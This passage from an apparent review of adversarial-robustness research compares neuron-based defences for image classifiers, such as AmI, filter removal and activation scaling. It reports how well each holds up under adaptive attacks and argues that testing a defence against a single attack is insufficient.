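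*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), a later version of the work, contains figures that count against the stronger setting. AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the network had classified correctly. Many of these were probably failed attacks rather than normal photographs, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower. Even so, a detector that flagged every image would have scored nearly as well.

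Ma and Ye also needed different settings for different attacks to match the original results. For one version of an attack that places a patch on the face, AmI's detection rate was 19% at the default setting and 97% after tuning. Someone using the detector wouldn't know in advance which attack to tune it for. The results even changed with the operating system and software library.

The same problem affects other defences that act while the network is in use. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found that none significantly improved on ordinary robust networks under careful attack, and some made the network weaker. A standard test can be misleading. In Kulkarni and Weng's comparison, one of these defences, CAAA, seemed to raise the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 75.7%,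 but under the nine attacks accuracy was 56.1%, the same as with no defence.

The table compares how severely the four neuron-based methods have been tested.

| Method | Attacks it faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking critical filters (Diviš and Hrúz) | Images made for the intact network | Generally no gain |
| Removing vulnerable filters (Ghorbani and Zou) | Images made for the intact network and for other networks | Large gain, but a new attack on the repaired network still works |
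| Keeping one class's neurons (Kulkarni and Weng) | Nine attacks, including some aimed at its main weakness | Gain of 0.6 to 3.0 points |
| Detecting disagreement, AmI (Tao and colleagues) | Seven existing attacks, then Carlini's | 94% detection, then 0% |

Only the third method has kept a gain under adaptive attacks, and its own designers chose those attacks. An independent attacker might do better, for example by searching for images that the undefended network still gets wrong after noise is added. None of the six attacks on the undefended network seems designed to find such images.

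In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) build the defence into training instead of changing a finished network. They add a small module that learns how to scale activations. Reversing the sign of the scaling makes the network more vulnerable, and training it to do badly in that mode improves its robustness in the normal one. They report consistent gains across several networks, datasets and training methods. Scaling avoids having to either keep or remove a neuron, which suits neurons that contribute to both correct decisions and errors.

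*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) masks parts of the input, not neurons, during training. This made the networks much more resistant to attacks that maximize the usual training loss, but their accuracy could still drop sharply when the attack instead maximized a measure based on the gaps between class scores. Testing a repair with only one attack is therefore not enough, even if the attack runs for many steps and targets the repaired network directly.
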